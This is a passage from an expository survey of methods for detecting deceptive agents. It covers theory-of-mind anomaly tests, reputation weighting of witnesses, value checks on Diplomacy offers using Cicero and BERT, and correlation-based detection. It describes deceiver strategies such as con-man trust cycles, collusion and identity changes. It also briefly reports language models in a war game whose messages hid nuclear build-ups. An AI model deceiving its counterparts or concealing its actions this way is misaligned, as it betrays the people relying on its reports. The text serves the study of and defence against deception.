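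The mechanism ended the exploitation, but the agent it protected had set out to deceive, and the opponent had merely seen through the bluff. An alarm therefore shows that an opponent isn't behaving as expected, possibly because it is honest and has understood the other player's trick. The experiment didn't test whether the mechanism could protect the level-0 column player, which suffered the largest losses.

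### False alarms and missed deceivers

The way the tests work leads to frequent false alarms. If the acceptable range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, about 20% of honest totals fall outside it. If it runs from the 30th to the 70th, about 60% do. The receiver applies both tests after every round, which gives an honest sender many chances to fail, and never restores a type it has rejected.

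In the simulations, the chance that the receiver would at some point reject a truly random sender stayed below 50% at the most lenient setting and rose to almost 100% at strict ones. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism "overly aggressive". After a false alarm, the receiver refuses all later offers, whatever the random sender does.

Tuning the tests is difficult because a designer can measure only one of the two kinds of error. The designer can simulate the known types to measure how often the tests wrongly reject them, but has no model of a deceiver that reasons further than the detector, and so can't measure how often one would pass.

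The mechanism assumes that a mismatch arises only because the opponent reasons at a different level. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prior or a simple modelling error could also cause one. Even an opponent that reasons less deeply than expected can trigger the alarm, because a level-k agent in this model represents only opponents at level k − 1. Alon and colleagues suggest adding the lower levels to the agent's list of opponents, and reporting how well each type fits instead of a plain yes or no. Reporting the fit would also help with an opponent that makes an occasional careless move.

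A deceiver can escape detection if it has no need to behave unusually. Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver must eventually depart from the type it imitates, because the victim already responds optimally to that type. This argument works for a sender that profits by making low offers, but it is weaker for E. E can report "closed" no more often than a vehicle with a faulty camera would, yet choose the mornings when an empty pass is most valuable to it. A's earnings would then match those expected with a faulty camera, and E's reports could pass both tests. To catch E, A would have to test whether the false reports coincide with days when E stands to gain.

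### The costs of thinking too deeply

Adding levels of reasoning is an alternative to looking for anomalies, but it also has drawbacks. *Between prudence and paranoia* compares agents with different depths of reasoning in the ultimatum game. Deep reasoning helps agents to deceive and to be reasonably sceptical when the opponent warrants it, but agents whose theory of mind is too sophisticated lose trust and reward. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon calls this overmentalisation, a tendency to see intentions in random or benign behaviour. For example, a receiver that expects clever senders to pose as random ones may mistake a truly random sender for a deceiver.

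Alon points out that this contradicts the common assumption that paranoid people have an impaired theory of mind or none at all. In the Aleph-IPOMDP, an agent with shallow reasoning can also become over-suspicious if its anomaly tests are too strict. Both explanations come from simulated agents, so neither establishes what happens in patients.

Suspicion can destroy useful communication even when nobody reports deception. *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* (Schulz et al., 2023) models a buyer whose choices reveal its preferences to a seller, who can use them to set prices. Buyers that understand this distort their choices, for instance by feigning interest in the item they like less. Suspicious sellers learn to reinterpret the choices or ignore them. A seller that ignores the choices can't be tricked by them, but it also learns nothing from an honest buyer.

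Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi studied the limits of theory-of-mind defences more generally. According to Alon and colleagues' summary, these limits depend on the setting in which agents communicate, and deceivers do well when they can exploit unchanging policies, learning biases or irrational behaviour. A defence that predicts what a rational sender would do can fail for any of these reasons. The work also assumes that the victim can, to some extent, use its theory of mind to recognise deceptive intent. A victim facing a deeper reasoner can't do this, so the limits are probably tighter in the situation the Aleph-IPOMDP addresses.

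Deeper reasoning may nevertheless spread through a population. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), by Sarkadi, introduces the Evolutionary Deception Game, in which deceivers and investigators of deception have different levels of theory of mind. Investigators must be one level higher than deceivers to dominate them, which produces a cycle in which each side has an incentive to reason more deeply. The outcome also depends on population size and on how agents learn from one another. Sarkadi concludes that theory of mind both enables deception and provides the defence against it.

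Alon contrasts these results with the finding that overmentalisation harms the agent that does it. Both can be true, because a depth of reasoning that defeats deceivers may still be wrong for dealing with simple, honest partners. Whether deeper reasoning helps depends partly on how common deceivers are.

Evolution doesn't always favour the deepest reasoners. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) models the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue for higher future gains. Strategies with bounded reasoning evolve and flourish if agents sometimes make reasoning mistakes and the future gains are tempting enough. The game doesn't involve deception, so the result is only a reason to doubt that an arms race is inevitable.

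### What the detector still has to know

The Aleph-IPOMDP drops a strong requirement of Bayesian role inference, that the deceiver's type be on the detector's list, but it still needs accurate models of every ordinary type the detector may meet. In the ultimatum game, the receiver knows all three types of level −1 sender, the payoffs and the amount of noise in the players' choices, and is uncertain only about which type it faces. An honest sender who behaved in a fourth way could look as unfamiliar to the receiver as a deceiver would.

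The receiver must also know its own payoffs and be able to simulate what it would normally earn. It can't use the reward test if rewards are hidden, as in the zero-sum game. An honest partner that improved its policy during the game could fail a test and have no way to regain the receiver's trust.

Alon and colleagues suggest applying similar tests to language models by comparing a model's output with what is expected in that context, and blocking users who use the model to manipulate others. They haven't tested this. In the ultimatum game, a sender has 11 possible offers and the receiver can simulate 200 sequences for each type. A conversation has no short list of moves, so a designer would first need a reliable way to decide which replies are normal.

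## Checking what agents say against outcomes and payoffs

The receiver in the ultimatum game judged its opponent partly by what it had earned so far. Detectors can also use such feedback to judge particular statements. A reputation system compares an agent's testimony with what happens later, and relies less on agents whose testimony was wrong. Before anyone acts, a value check estimates who would gain and lose if an offer were false.

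### Testimony as a belief function

Suppose a sixth vehicle, F, joins the radio channel, and A wants to know whether to rely on it. A can ask vehicles that have already dealt with F. Yu and Singh call these vehicles witnesses in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* (2003). Witnesses in their system report only what they have observed themselves, because A could otherwise count one observation several times as it spread from agent to agent.

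Each witness answers with a belief function, here three numbers that add up to 1: its belief that F is trustworthy, m(T), its belief that F is not, m(¬T), and an uncommitted share, m(U). The uncommitted share distinguishes a witness that knows little about F from one that distrusts it. A witness calculates these numbers from its last ten dealings with F, each rated from 0 to 1. In Yu and Singh's simulations, ratings of 0.5 or more count towards trust, those of 0.1 or less count against it, and the rest stay uncommitted. If B has given F seven ratings of at least 0.5, one of 0.1 and two in between, its testimony is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2).

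A combines testimonies by Dempster's rule, which multiplies each part of one by each part of the other. Belief times belief, or belief times uncommitted, counts as belief. Belief times disbelief is a contradiction, so the rule discards it and rescales the rest. If C's testimony is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the contradictions come to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.20, and the combined belief is

(0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

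The combined disbelief is 0.10, and 0.05 stays uncommitted. A is now more confident than either witness, which makes sense only if B and C made separate observations.

### Lowering the weight of inaccurate witnesses

Yu and Singh model three kinds of deceptive witness. For a true rating x, a "complementary" witness gives 1 − x. The other two exaggerate by a coefficient α, one upward, giving α + x − αx, and the other downward, giving x − αx/(1 − α). With α = 0.1 and a true rating of 0.9, the three witnesses give 0.1, 0.91 and 0.80.

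To detect them, A uses a version of the weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth designed for combining advisers of unknown quality. Every witness starts with a weight w of 1. Before combining testimonies, A multiplies each witness's belief and disbelief by its weight and moves the remainder to the uncommitted share. After dealing with F and giving it a rating ρ, A converts each testimony to a probability P and updates the weight:

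P = (m(T) + m(U)) / (1 + m(U))

new w = w × (1 − |P − ρ| / 2).

The divisor of 2 comes from a setting that a designer can change. With this value, a single error can reduce a witness's weight by at most half.

Suppose that in each of three rounds, B honestly gives (0.8, 0, 0.2), E falsely gives (0, 0.8, 0.2), and A rates F at 0.9. B's probability is 1/1.2 ≈ 0.833, so A multiplies B's weight by 1 − 0.067/2 ≈ 0.967. E's probability is 0.2/1.2 ≈ 0.167, so A multiplies E's weight by 1 − 0.733/2 ≈ 0.633.

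| Round | B's weight before | E's weight before | A's combined estimate for F | B's weight after | E's weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

In the first round the two testimonies cancel out. By the third, A's estimate is much closer to its own rating, although A knows nothing about E's motives.

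The example calculates P from each witness's original testimony, as Yu and Singh's text suggests, but their formula uses the weighted testimony. Under the formula, a discredited witness's P moves towards 0.5, so its later lies usually reduce its weight less.

Either way, weights never rise, because no multiplier is greater than 1. B is honest but loses about 3% of its weight per round, because its testimony never matches A's rating exactly. After 20 rounds, it would have about half its original weight. That loss would be harmless in the original algorithm, which takes a weighted average and so depends only on relative weights. Here, a lower weight turns honest testimony into uncertainty. A could avoid the problem by dividing all the weights by the largest after each round.

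### How well the update worked in simulation

Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents, with ten of each deceptive kind and 70 honest ones. The exaggerators used α = 0.1. Agents looked for witnesses by asking up to four neighbours, who could refer them to others in chains of up to six steps. At the start, they found only 10% of the available witnesses. After 15,000 cycles they found half, because they had changed their neighbours based on experience.

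The average weight of complementary witnesses fell from 1 to about 0.2 over 5,000 cycles, while honest witnesses kept almost all of theirs. Those cycles gave each agent only about 50 queries of its own, which makes the result less reassuring about B's slow decline. Exaggerators were harder to catch. Even with α = 0.3, those that rated others too low kept a weight of roughly 0.7 or more. Yu and Singh say that their method effectively detects witnesses lying to different degrees, but a witness with 70% of its weight still has a lot of influence.

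Prediction error, the gap between A's estimate and its own rating, fell from 0.31 to about 0.17 after 5,000 cycles and below 0.05 after 8,000. At 5,000 cycles, going from one witness to six reduced the error only from 0.20 to 0.17. Yu and Singh attribute the improvement over time to the weights, but all their agents began with no experience of one another, so some of it probably came from witnesses learning more about the agents they were rating. A run with fixed weights would have separated the two effects, but they don't report one.

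### Pricing an offer

Reputation systems need a history of each agent's behaviour, but *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for deception in a single offer by checking whether it is too good to be true. The paper studies Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and need 18 to win. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time, so nothing forces them to keep their promises.

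The detector first uses a parser to turn a message into a graph of who does what to whom, then extracts the orders that the sender requests and those it promises. It then uses the value function u from Cicero, a Diplomacy program that plays at a competitive human level. This function estimates each player's future reward for any combination of orders in a given position.

Let i be the recipient and j the sender. The offer asks for action âᵢ and promises âⱼ. Without the offer, the recipient would play aᵢ, and a treacherous sender would play aⱼ. The detector calculates three differences:

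Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting if the sender keeps its promise. Switch is what the recipient loses by accepting if the sender breaks its promise. Edge is what a sender that breaks its promise gains from the recipient's acceptance. The detector doesn't know the recipient's real plan, so it uses an action sampled from Cicero's policy instead.

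E might offer to deliver A's parcels to the houses on the pass if A takes the valley road. Suppose A gets 8 if both keep the deal, 5 if A takes the pass anyway while E carries the parcels, and 1 if A takes the valley road but E leaves the parcels behind. Bait is then 3 (8 − 5) and Switch is 7 (8 − 1). If E gets 9 by breaking its promise after A accepts, and 4 if both follow their own plans, Edge is 5 (9 − 4).

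All three values are positive, but they would also be positive for many honest bargains. A good deal benefits the recipient, often exposes it to betrayal, and may tempt the sender. Like a table of payoffs, the values show that the sender would benefit from lying, so the detector also needs evidence from the message itself. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore feed a small neural network the three values and a numerical representation of the message's wording from BERT, a language model. They train the network on 344 messages whose proposals experts had annotated, plus 1,500 that the parser had processed.

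### What counts as a lie in the data

The labels come from *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which collected 17,289 messages from twelve games. Players had to mark each message as truthful or as a lie before the program would send it. The instructions defined lying as saying what one knows to be false in order to deceive the listener. Strategic omissions and long messages that mixed truth and lies also counted as lies. Senders marked about 5% of messages as lies. Recipients marked the messages they suspected, but they detected lies poorly, with an F1 score for lies (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.225.

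The labels record what senders intended when they wrote, which may differ from what they later did. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes a case in which France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. The paper treats this as evidence that human labels aren't always correct. But France may have meant what it said and then changed its mind, in which case the label is right and France broke a promise without lying.

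Many lies contain no proposal, so a value function has no orders to evaluate. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the 842 lies by keywords such as "support" and "attack", and only 286 concerned moves. Others were excuses, professions of friendship or claims not to know something. In an example from *PU-Lie* (2025), which describes another detector for the same games, Italy falsely insists that it has been truthful all game.

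### Precision and recall

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 other messages from the twelve games, 80 of them lies. For comparison, they gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model each message, the position and the orders Cicero expected from the sender. In one version, the model judged directly whether the sender was deceptive. In the other, it compared the expected orders with the message, and the sender was flagged if at least half of the orders didn't match.

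| Detector | Precision (share of flags that were correct) | Recall (share of lies caught) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct judgement | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, comparison of orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Value check with wording | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Same, with hand-corrected proposals | 0.960 | 0.300 |

When Llama judged messages directly, it flagged 45.5% of them. Flagging that many at random would have caught 45.5% of the lies with a precision of 0.08, so the model did only slightly better than chance. In one false alarm, it concluded that France was contradicting itself because Cicero had predicted a different order, although that order was only one of many reasonable moves. The article's introduction describes Llama as fine-tuned, but the project page, *Should I Trust You?* (2025), says it was only prompted, which makes it a weaker baseline.

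The value check caught 19 lies and raised one false alarm. With only 20 flags, the 95% interval for its precision runs from about 76% to 99%. The false alarm flagged a real temptation as a lie: Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia but kept its word.

Of the 61 missed lies, 41 contained no proposal that the parser could extract. Correcting the parser's output by hand for the other 20 exposed about five more lies. The detector's strength is its precision, although Wongkamjan and colleagues say they aim to maximise recall. The detector suits a system designed to interrupt players rarely and have them take each interruption seriously.

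How much the value function contributed is unclear, because they don't report results for the network using the wording alone. The training and test messages also came from the same games, so the network may have learned how particular players write when they lie. Peskov and colleagues reduced this risk by setting aside whole games for testing, although some players took part in more than one game.

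A second test used games between humans and Cicero. The messages had no lie labels, so reviewers compared the promises in flagged messages with the orders that the senders later gave. The value check flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 0.727, while the Llama version that compared orders flagged 6.6% with a precision of 0.282. If 5% of these messages were lies, as in the first set, the value check caught about a fifth of them. Its drop in precision from 0.950 is hard to interpret because the players were different and a "lie" now meant a broken commitment.

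### An agent that is honest until the stakes are high

A deceiver gains most from a reputation by being honest when little is at stake and then telling one large lie. Yu and Singh's update does not depend on the stakes. If E testifies honestly about 30 small loads and then lies about one worth a hundred times as much, it loses the same share of its weight as it would for lying about a small load. Kerr and Cohen (2009) call this weakness value imbalance in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, where they describe sellers that deliver small orders and cheat on large ones. They say that Yu and Singh's system, among others, has this weakness.

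They also describe agents that cheat just before leaving a market, when a bad reputation can no longer hurt them, and agents that return under new names. Under Yu and Singh's rule, agents can benefit from changing names because a new witness starts with a weight of 1. After three lies, E could raise its weight from 0.25 back to 1 by changing its name.

A deceiver may not need a new name if trust recovers easily. Salehi-Abari and White, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, simulate a "con-man" that deals honestly a fixed number of times, cheats once, and repeats the cycle. They test it on Yu and Singh's 2000 model, in which an agent's trust in a partner depends on their direct dealings and ranges from −1 to 1. Once trust is positive, each honest dealing closes 5% of the gap between current trust and 1, while cheating lowers trust far more. With 20 honest dealings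 per cycle, the victim trusts the con-man more after each fraud than after the one before. Trust climbs to 0.64 and falls to 0.28 in the first cycle, climbs to 0.74 and falls to 0.49 in the second, and climbs to 0.82 and falls to 0.63 in the third.

Two other trust models, Regret and FIRE, were also vulnerable. In Regret, a con-man that cheated once after every five honest dealings settled at a trust score of 0.66, and one that cheated after every 40 reached 0.95. Salehi-Abari and White propose that each fraud should slow the recovery of trust and increase the next penalty. In their simulations, this exposed every con-man they tested, though those that cheated less often took longer. The change would penalize an honest vehicle just as heavily if its camera failed once in every 21 reports.

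Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, find that build-up can do surprisingly little harm. They measure how much a user can learn from a witness's yes-or-no ratings about what the witness really observed. If 80% of witnesses are honest, the rest switch from truth to lies at some point, and the user can check every past rating, the user loses only about 0.7 of the 10 bits of information that ten ratings could carry. The loss is the same as if the attackers had lied from the start, because once the user has caught a witness in a lie, it knows that all later ratings are false and can reverse them. Attackers do more harm by mixing truth and lies unpredictably. In the most harmful attack with two ratings, attackers make the first rating truthful with a probability of only one third, provided that the user can check every past rating and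 more than a quarter of witnesses are honest.

Their measure assumes that the user knows how attackers behave. It also gives every rating the same importance, so E could do little harm by this measure and still ruin A with one lie on a day when a lot is at stake. Yu and Singh's update discounts a known liar's testimony but does not reverse it.

The value check has an advantage here, because Edge rises with the stakes and a good record doesn't lower it. But the check still needs an offer with identifiable moves. In one of the games that Peskov and colleagues recorded, Italy, despite its earlier betrayals, persuaded every remaining player that it would accept a draw, then attacked and eliminated Austria. The detector would have had nothing to evaluate in that offer, because an agreement to draw contains no orders.

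### Colluding witnesses and honest mistakes

Dempster's rule treats each testimony as separate evidence, so colluding witnesses can use it to amplify a lie. If three witnesses all repeat E's false testimony of (0, 0.8, 0.2) and only B contradicts them, A's first estimate for F is 0.04 instead of 0.50. If A deals with F anyway and all three lose weight as E did in the example, the estimate for the fourth round is 0.65. The update can therefore correct the estimate, but the lie does the most harm in the first few decisions. Yu and Singh didn't test collusion, and their deceivers lied about everybody. Colluders could keep their weights high by telling the truth about every vehicle except F.

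The Diplomacy detector examines one sender at a time. In another of the recorded games, England, France and Russia attacked Germany together after each had given false assurances. Switch measures what Germany would lose if one of them broke its word, but three betrayals in the same turn could do more harm than the three separate estimates suggest.

The opposite problem is that A can discount an honest witness. If B judges F through an iced camera, B's testimony will be wrong and A will lower B's weight exactly as it lowered E's. This is sensible if A only wants good predictions, but it would be unfair if the firms used the weights to decide whom to expel. A will also lower B's weight if F treats the two differently, for instance by reporting promptly to one and late to the other, because B's accurate account of its own dealings with F would then be a poor guide to A's.

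An agent may appear to break an offer because the parser misread it. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes a case where Italy promised a retreat if its unit was dislodged. The parser read this as an unconditional promise to move to Serbia, so Italy appeared deceptive when it didn't go there. The value check could also flag a novice who sincerely proposes a bad plan, because the plan may accidentally expose the recipient and benefit the sender.

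### Outcomes that nobody observes

If E falsely warns A about F, A doesn't discover the lie, just as it doesn't discover that a report of a closed pass is false. A stays away from F, never rates it, and leaves E's weight at 1. To test E's warnings, A would have to ignore some of them. If it tested one in ten, E could give about 30 false warnings before its weight fell to 0.25.

Wang and colleagues show that if users can never verify past ratings, attackers can make the ratings useless once they make up half of all witnesses. If users can verify past ratings, even with limited accuracy, attackers need a far larger majority. To make the ratings useless over five ratings, they would need no more than one witness in 32 to be honest.

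Delay also helps a deceiver. In Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, buyers learn only after 14 days whether a seller has cheated them, so a seller with a good reputation can keep cheating until the first complaints arrive. In other settings, the target may never see the evidence. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a war game in which language models see only part of the map. Of the messages players sent on turns when they built a nuclear silo, only 14% mentioned anything nuclear, and 36% were placid or about the economy. The researchers could compare messages with actions because they had records of both.

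A value check can judge an offer without knowing its outcome, which is its main advantage over reputation. Its designers still need outcomes or confessions to train and test it. Both are available in Diplomacy, because all orders become public after each turn and the players labelled their own lies, but few commercial negotiations provide both. If neither is available, a detector can compare an agent's reports with those of agents that usually agree with it.

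### A value function learned from other players

Cicero's estimates depend on the style of play it has learned, and other players may value the same position differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus, another Diplomacy program, abandoned areas that human players would consider vital to defend and pushed into others that were easier to hold. If a player like this offered to leave a border open, a detector that expected human play could conclude that it would never keep the promise. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), the language model Kimi-K2 played aggressively against weak opponents but with restraint against strong ones, so an estimate of what it gains from betraying one set of opponents may be wrong for another.

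An error in one payoff can reverse the conclusion about whether an agent is likely to keep its promise. In the parcel example, E's Edge of 5 was based on a value of 9 for breaking the promise. If E's owner must pay a penalty of 6 for undelivered parcels, breaking the promise is worth only 3, and Edge becomes −1. A, unaware of the penalty, would distrust the offer even though E gains more by honouring it. Retraining the value function on the new players' games would help, but only if those games show how the players act when keeping a promise is no longer in their interest.

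## Models that need no knowledge of the subject

The correlation method that Santos and Li proposed in 2010 predicts an agent's report from those of agents with related knowledge, and treats the report as suspect if it differs from the prediction. It therefore doesn't need the outcomes that a reputation score depends on, or the program that a value check uses to estimate what each side stands to gain.

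The idea suits systems in which several advisers answer the same questions. *Detecting Deception in Intelligent Systems I* deals with such programs for diagnosis and decision support.

### Predicting one report from the others

The prediction method comes from GroupLens, a system that Paul Resnick and colleagues introduced in 1994 to recommend articles on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. It guessed how much a reader would like an article from the ratings of readers with related tastes. Santos and Johnson had already borrowed from this field in 2004. For reports, the formula is

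predicted report of a = x̄ₐ + Σ_b r_ab (x_b − x̄_b) / Σ_b |r_ab|

Here x̄ₐ is agent a's average past report. For each neighbour b, x_b is its present report, x̄_b its average past report, and r_ab the correlation between the past reports of a and b. The prediction starts from a's own average and moves up or down with the neighbours, with more weight on those closely correlated with a.

Suppose that 1 stands for "open" and 0 for "closed", and that the detector predicts E's report from those of B and C. All three vehicles have an average of 0.5. E's correlation is 0.9 with B and 0.3 with C. This morning B reports "open" and C reports "closed", so the prediction for E is

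0.5 + (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.5)) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5 + 0.30 / 1.2 = 0.75.

Subtracting each neighbour's average corrects for how often it reports "open". If D is cautious and reports "open" on only one morning in five, an "open" from D is 0.8 above its average and raises the prediction a lot, while a "closed" is only 0.2 below and lowers it a little. D is also useful if it nearly always reports the opposite of E. Their correlation is then negative, so a "closed" from D raises the prediction for E.

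### How surprising a report has to be

The detector also needs a measure of how far honest reports usually fall from their predictions. Suppose E's past errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If E now reports "closed", the error is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, which is 3.75 standard deviations from zero.

Errors don't follow a bell curve when reports can only be 0 or 1. If they did, an honest report would miss by this much less than once in 5,000 mornings. For vehicles that report "open" half the time, a correlation of 0.9 means B agreed with E on 95 mornings out of 100, and a correlation of 0.3 means C agreed with E on 65. If B's disagreements with E are unrelated to C's, E's honest reports miss the prediction by at least 0.75 whenever E and B disagree, which happens on 5% of mornings. The standard deviation is 0.24, so a threshold of three standard deviations would flag all of these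 reports. If 5% of all reports were lies and the detector caught every one, nearly half of its flags would still be wrong.

A designer can avoid this mistake by counting how often honest reports in the record were off by as much as the suspect one. Adding more neighbours also helps, because it averages out the faults in B's camera, but the designer still can't use their reports to predict a fault in E's camera.

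Santos and Li found the method effective in their experiments and also measured how different factors affected the detection rate. In preliminary experiments, they tried it on misinformation and on systems with more than one deceiver. Misinformation is hard to distinguish from deception because an error departs from the prediction just as a lie does. Multiple deceivers are also a hard case, since a second deceiver may distort the prediction for the first.

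### From single reports to whole stories

A one-word radio report gives the detector only one number to test, but people usually support a claim with other claims. *Deception detection in human reasoning* (Li and Santos, 2011) proposed using these as well. Its method finds inconsistencies in what a person communicates, looks for the reasoning behind them, and estimates the likelihood of deception from cues in that reasoning. An initial experiment showed that the method could identify and explain inconsistent communications. The paper left much of the work of measuring and verifying the cues for later.

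Their 2012 paper derives such cues from the direction of reasoning. An honest speaker reasons from evidence to a conclusion, while a deceiver starts with the conclusion and works out what else would be true if it were. Suppose E wants the others to believe that the pass is closed. It claims that snow fell overnight, the barrier is down and the hotel at the top is shut. But E still relies on its real beliefs for anything it hasn't thought to change, so it might add that it will finish its round by ten, which it can do only by crossing the pass.

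Li and Santos look for four signs of this kind of reasoning:

- Inconsistency with the speaker's usual beliefs shows up in a "correlation network", which links the speaker to agents whose answers on a particular claim have tracked the speaker's in the past.
- Untruthfulness, a departure from what honest people with the same conclusion would believe, shows up in a "consensus network", which links agents that share a conclusion.
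- Propagation is the spread of a change from one claim to those closely related to it, with less effect on more distant ones.
- Functionality is the usefulness of the changed claims for reaching the deceiver's conclusion.

Together, the two networks make deception harder to hide. If E changes only a few claims, its story will contain details that don't fit a closed pass. If it changes everything that an honest believer would say differently, it moves further from its own usual reports. A speaker with no record avoids the second problem, because the detector can measure only untruthfulness.

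A deceiver can also show fewer signs by saying less. If E reports only "closed", the report can still be inconsistent with its record, but the other three signs don't apply because there are no supporting claims to compare with an honest believer's.

### A simulated false accusation

Li and Santos tested these ideas on a fictional court case from a Hong Kong television episode, in which one person falsely accuses another of a crime. They chose a simulation because researchers rarely know both the truth of a real case and enough about how the deceiver reasoned.

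Li and Santos represented the deceptive accuser's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node is a claim and the links carry conditional probabilities. For example, the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the accused drove the accuser home if he knew her address. A second network represented an honest accuser in the same situation. Li and Santos created 29 truthful agents by making slightly altered copies of the two networks, 19 from the deceptive accuser's and 10 from the honest accuser's. They ran each agent's network 100 times with different evidence to create a record of past beliefs.

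To generate the false story, Li and Santos added the accusation to the deceiver's network as if it were evidence. They then found the most probable complete set of answers and calculated the probability of each claim with all the others fixed at those answers. Calculating each probability separately can produce a story that contradicts itself. For example, if exactly one of ten people will win a lottery, each has a 10% chance, so judging each person separately would produce a story in which nobody wins. Finally, they turned the probabilities into "true", "false" or "unknown", with 0.66 as the threshold for "true".

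The story contained 16 claims. The simulation fixed four of them as evidence, and nine of the other twelve differed from what the accuser would have said if honest. The detector flagged eight of these nine at a threshold of three standard deviations. The ninth, about where some drugs came from, scored 2.93. The three unaltered claims scored 0, 0.04 and 0.48, so any threshold between 0.48 and 2.93 would have separated all nine altered claims from the three unaltered ones.

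The separation is clear, but three unaltered claims are too few to estimate a false positive rate. Li and Santos don't report how often the same threshold would flag a claim by one of the 29 truthful agents. The conditions were also favourable, since 19 of those agents had nearly the same beliefs as the deceiver, and few real speakers have so many close counterparts.

Untruthfulness was much harder to detect. The three claims in the false story that differed from an honest accuser's scored only 0.95, 1.44 and 1.59. Li and Santos attribute the low scores to the similarity between the two networks, which differ only in the prior probabilities of two claims. They had expected this deceiver to be convincing, and a detector with no record of her past statements would have had little reason to suspect her.

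### Telling a lie from a mistake

An inconsistent claim may be an error rather than a lie, so Li and Santos compared the false story with "misinformative" ones, which they made by adding random errors to the inferred beliefs. In the false story, the changes were largest among claims closely linked to others and smallest at the edges of the network. Random errors would not be expected to produce this pattern.

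The correlation between inconsistency and untruthfulness across the claims also differed. It was −0.52 in the false story and ranged from 0.31 to 0.98 in the misinformative stories. Li and Santos had predicted a negative correlation for deception because a deceiver works hardest on the claims that seem important. Those claims become inconsistent but convincing, while neglected details stay consistent but don't fit the story. A random error is more likely to make a claim depart from both the speaker's habits and the beliefs of others.

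The negative correlation depends on two of the twelve claims, one about whether the accused was new to the venue and one about a disputed payment. The deceiver left both unchanged, and they had the highest untruthfulness scores. The correlation across the other ten claims is about +0.35, which is within the range for random error. Removing the two claims isn't a fair test of the theory, because they are the kind of neglected detail that Li and Santos predicted. But a deceiver who remembered to change those two details might not have shown the pattern.

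To test for functionality, the detector used past data to predict each suspicious claim from the conclusion and the fixed evidence. If the prediction matched what the speaker said, the claim counted as functional. Six of seven claims in the false story were functional, compared with none of three in a typical misinformative story. This fits the theory because the simulated deceiver had derived her claims from the accusation, while the random errors in the misinformative story were not made to support any conclusion.

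However, many honest mistakes aren't random. Suppose B's owner receives a faulty bulletin and tells B that snow has closed the pass. B believes this and reports that the pass is closed, the barrier is down and the hotel is shut. B looks like a deceiver by these signs, because its claims depart from its usual reports, the changes spread to related claims, and all of them support the conclusion. B might differ from E in the neglected details, because B would sincerely expect to finish late. In the court case, those details accounted for only two claims.

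Li and Santos returned to the problem in *Discriminating deception from truth and misinformation* (2020), which infers a speaker's intent from patterns of reasoning. Santos said that, to the best of their knowledge, no other method both detects deception and separates malicious from benign acts, according to Dartmouth Engineering, where they developed the method. To support that claim in cases like B's, an experiment would have to include speakers who reason carefully from a false belief, because random errors are easier to distinguish from a deceiver's planned changes.

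### A history without lies

A detector learns what is normal for E from E's record, so it needs a record without lies, as the 2012 simulation assumed. If E has lied regularly, the detector will treat the lies as normal.

Suppose B is E's only neighbour and an honest E would agree with B on 95 mornings out of 100. If E was honest during the training period, the detector predicts 1 when B reports "open", and the standard deviation of past errors is about 0.22. A false "closed" from E is then 4.5 standard deviations out. If E instead reported "closed" on a quarter of the training mornings when it believed the pass was open, its average report falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The prediction then falls to 0.875, and the standard deviation of past errors rises to 0.38. The same lie is only 2.3 standard deviations out, so a threshold of three would miss it. B's honesty doesn't prevent this, because the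 detector has learned how E reports when B is honest, and that pattern includes E's lies.

Updating the record creates the same risk. If E starts with rare lies and the detector misses some, the missed lies enter the record as normal behaviour and make later lies less unusual by comparison. The firms could avoid this by training only on reports from before E had a motive to lie, if they know when that was. They could also train only on reports that someone has checked, but then they would need to know the outcomes, and correlation was meant to work without them.

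The consensus network is less vulnerable to a bad record because it compares E with other agents. But if C and D also lie about the pass, their stories will make E's look normal.

### What takes the place of expert knowledge

The method doesn't need an expert to write down why passes close, but it does need agents with overlapping knowledge. If what B sees is unrelated to what E sees, the correlation between their reports will be close to zero, and B's report won't help predict E's. The agents must also have answered comparable questions many times. They can build a record of 100 answers to "Is the pass open?", which comes up every morning, but not to a question that comes up once, such as whether two firms should merge.

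Even on familiar questions, agents' reports may not be comparable. If C uses "closed" to mean closed to heavy lorries while E means closed to everyone, their reports will differ on some mornings although they agree about the road. If this difference in usage stayed constant, it would lower the correlation between their reports but do little other harm. But if C changed its usage after the training period, the detector could wrongly flag its reports as dishonest.

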